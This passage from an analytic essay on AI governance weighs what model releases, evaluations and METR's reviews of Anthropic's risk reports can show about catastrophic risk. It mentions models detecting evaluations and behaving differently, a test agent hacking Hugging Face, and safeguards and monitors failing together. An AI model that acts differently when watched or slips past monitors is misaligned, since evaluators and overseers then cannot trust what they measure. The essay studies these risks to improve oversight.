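Models can also respond to tests. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) cites evidence that advanced models can become aware that they are being evaluated and work out why. It compares this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and changed the engine's performance during them. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but a model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

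Evidence from an AI release can also go out of date sooner than evidence about a fishery. A cod stock changes, but it remains the same stock, so records from the 1980s still provide some evidence about it. A developer may replace its model several times a year, and then has to judge the new model using data from the old one's release, though the new model may have abilities the old one lacked.

### Harms that a release can reveal

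Flattery was well suited to learning by release because it happened in many conversations, users could see it, and OpenAI could stop it. Wrong answers, rude refusals and crude scams that slip past a filter are similar. To learn about slower harms, such as a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on AI, the developer needs a comparison group that lasts long enough for the harm to appear. Someone also has to look for hidden harms, because users may never find out that a model has leaked their private data.

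Learning by experiment does not work for a catastrophe that can happen only once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes severe disasters, from which people could recover, from permanent outcomes such as extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Survivors can change their policy after a recoverable disaster, but after a permanent outcome it is too late to apply any lesson.

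A clean record offers little reassurance about catastrophes that would end the series of releases. After a hundred releases without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the risk per release. That is far too high for such an event, and the calculation assumes that all hundred releases carried the same risk. If later models are more capable, the early releases are even weaker evidence about the latest one.

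Researchers can still study parts of the path to a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki break it into steps, from a first failure, through its spread, to failed attempts to stop it, and require separate evidence for each. Developers could plant examples of bad behaviour and count how many their monitors catch, or measure how quickly engineers can shut a system down.

Combining the results is harder, because testing each safeguard separately does not show how often they all fail together. Suppose three safeguards each fail in 10% of tests. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. But if a single cause, such as a model that recognises tests, defeats all three in 1% of real cases, the true figure is at least ten times as high.

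The early stages can themselves be dangerous. The agent that hacked Hugging Face was still being tested, and so were the Claude models in Anthropic's four incidents. A limited release reduces the number of users, but one capable agent with internet access can affect people who never agreed to take part.

### A verdict that depends on what models cannot do

Developers therefore have to rely on arguments instead of trials when the harm could be catastrophic. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend, was low for the models it had on 15 July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were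 limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The conclusion that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited may well be true, but it has to be checked again whenever models become more capable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) track the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, and it would have grown by about 85% between 15 July and the publication of METR's review on 20 October. Task length doesn't directly measure the ability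 to cause a catastrophe, but growth this fast means that an argument from limited capability needs to state the date it applies to.

A model's limits are also getting harder to establish. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, then a new Anthropic model, 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. That is reasonable, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own argument that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The managers of the two-model fishery had the same problem with stock sizes outside their records.

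Risk assessments can change within a few months. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" between its two reports that year. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

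METR has at times counted a release without major incidents as evidence of safety. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March, METR was confident about the model Claude Opus 4.6 partly because it had been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. One of the four security incidents that Anthropic later disclosed had involved an early version of that model in January. That incident happened in a test, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement, but it illustrates that "no known incidents" depends on how hard people have looked. According to the same commentary on the risk report, Anthropic also went eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests.

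Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it removed nothing from it. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers have to trust METR's reading of it. In a June progress report, METR (2026) favoured regular assessments of a whole company over a single check when a model comes out. Regular assessments suit the problem better because companies use their most capable models internally before release, and the risk can grow between launches.

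### Oversight after release

Governments have begun to require or request more of this checking. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. It also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, following an agreed plan. A sandbox is closer to active adaptation than an ordinary launch is, because the test is planned in advance and the supervisor can suspend it. But like the proposed pilot on the Fraser River, a sandbox may be too small to produce the reaction that a full release would.

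In the United States the commitments are voluntary. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check the companies against.

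Gasser and colleagues think that more monitoring will not be enough, because the measures become less reliable over time. Developers train models to do well on public tests, and test questions leak into training data, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4. This makes a high score less informative than it used to be. They want a body whose main job is to check whether the tests still track real risks. It would watch for sudden perfect scores and for test gains that are not matched in real use. They also recommend using several separate measures instead of one overall score, and say every major evaluation framework should expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still works.

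They call this governing by learning, and distinguish it from adaptive governance, which they think relies too heavily on its instruments. They cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after deployment remains underdeveloped and gets much less money and attention than testing before release. Without that monitoring, there is little evidence on whether the earlier tests predicted what happened after release.

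The proposal is in tension with the demand for rules fixed in advance. If officials can revise a measure whenever they lose faith in it, a company can also press them to revise one that has produced an unwelcome result. Gasser and colleagues point to a partial answer in the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI-enabled devices. A "predetermined change control plan" sets out which modifications a maker intends to make and how it will validate them. The maker can still change the product, but it commits to the test before seeing the result.

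Expiry dates can also make it harder to tell real improvement from a change in the standard. When Canada replaced the limit for northern cod, the stock's status improved by more than the number of fish did. Replacing an AI safety test could have the same effect, and the regulator would no longer be able to compare new models with old ones. Running both tests on a few models would show how much of any improvement came from the change of test.
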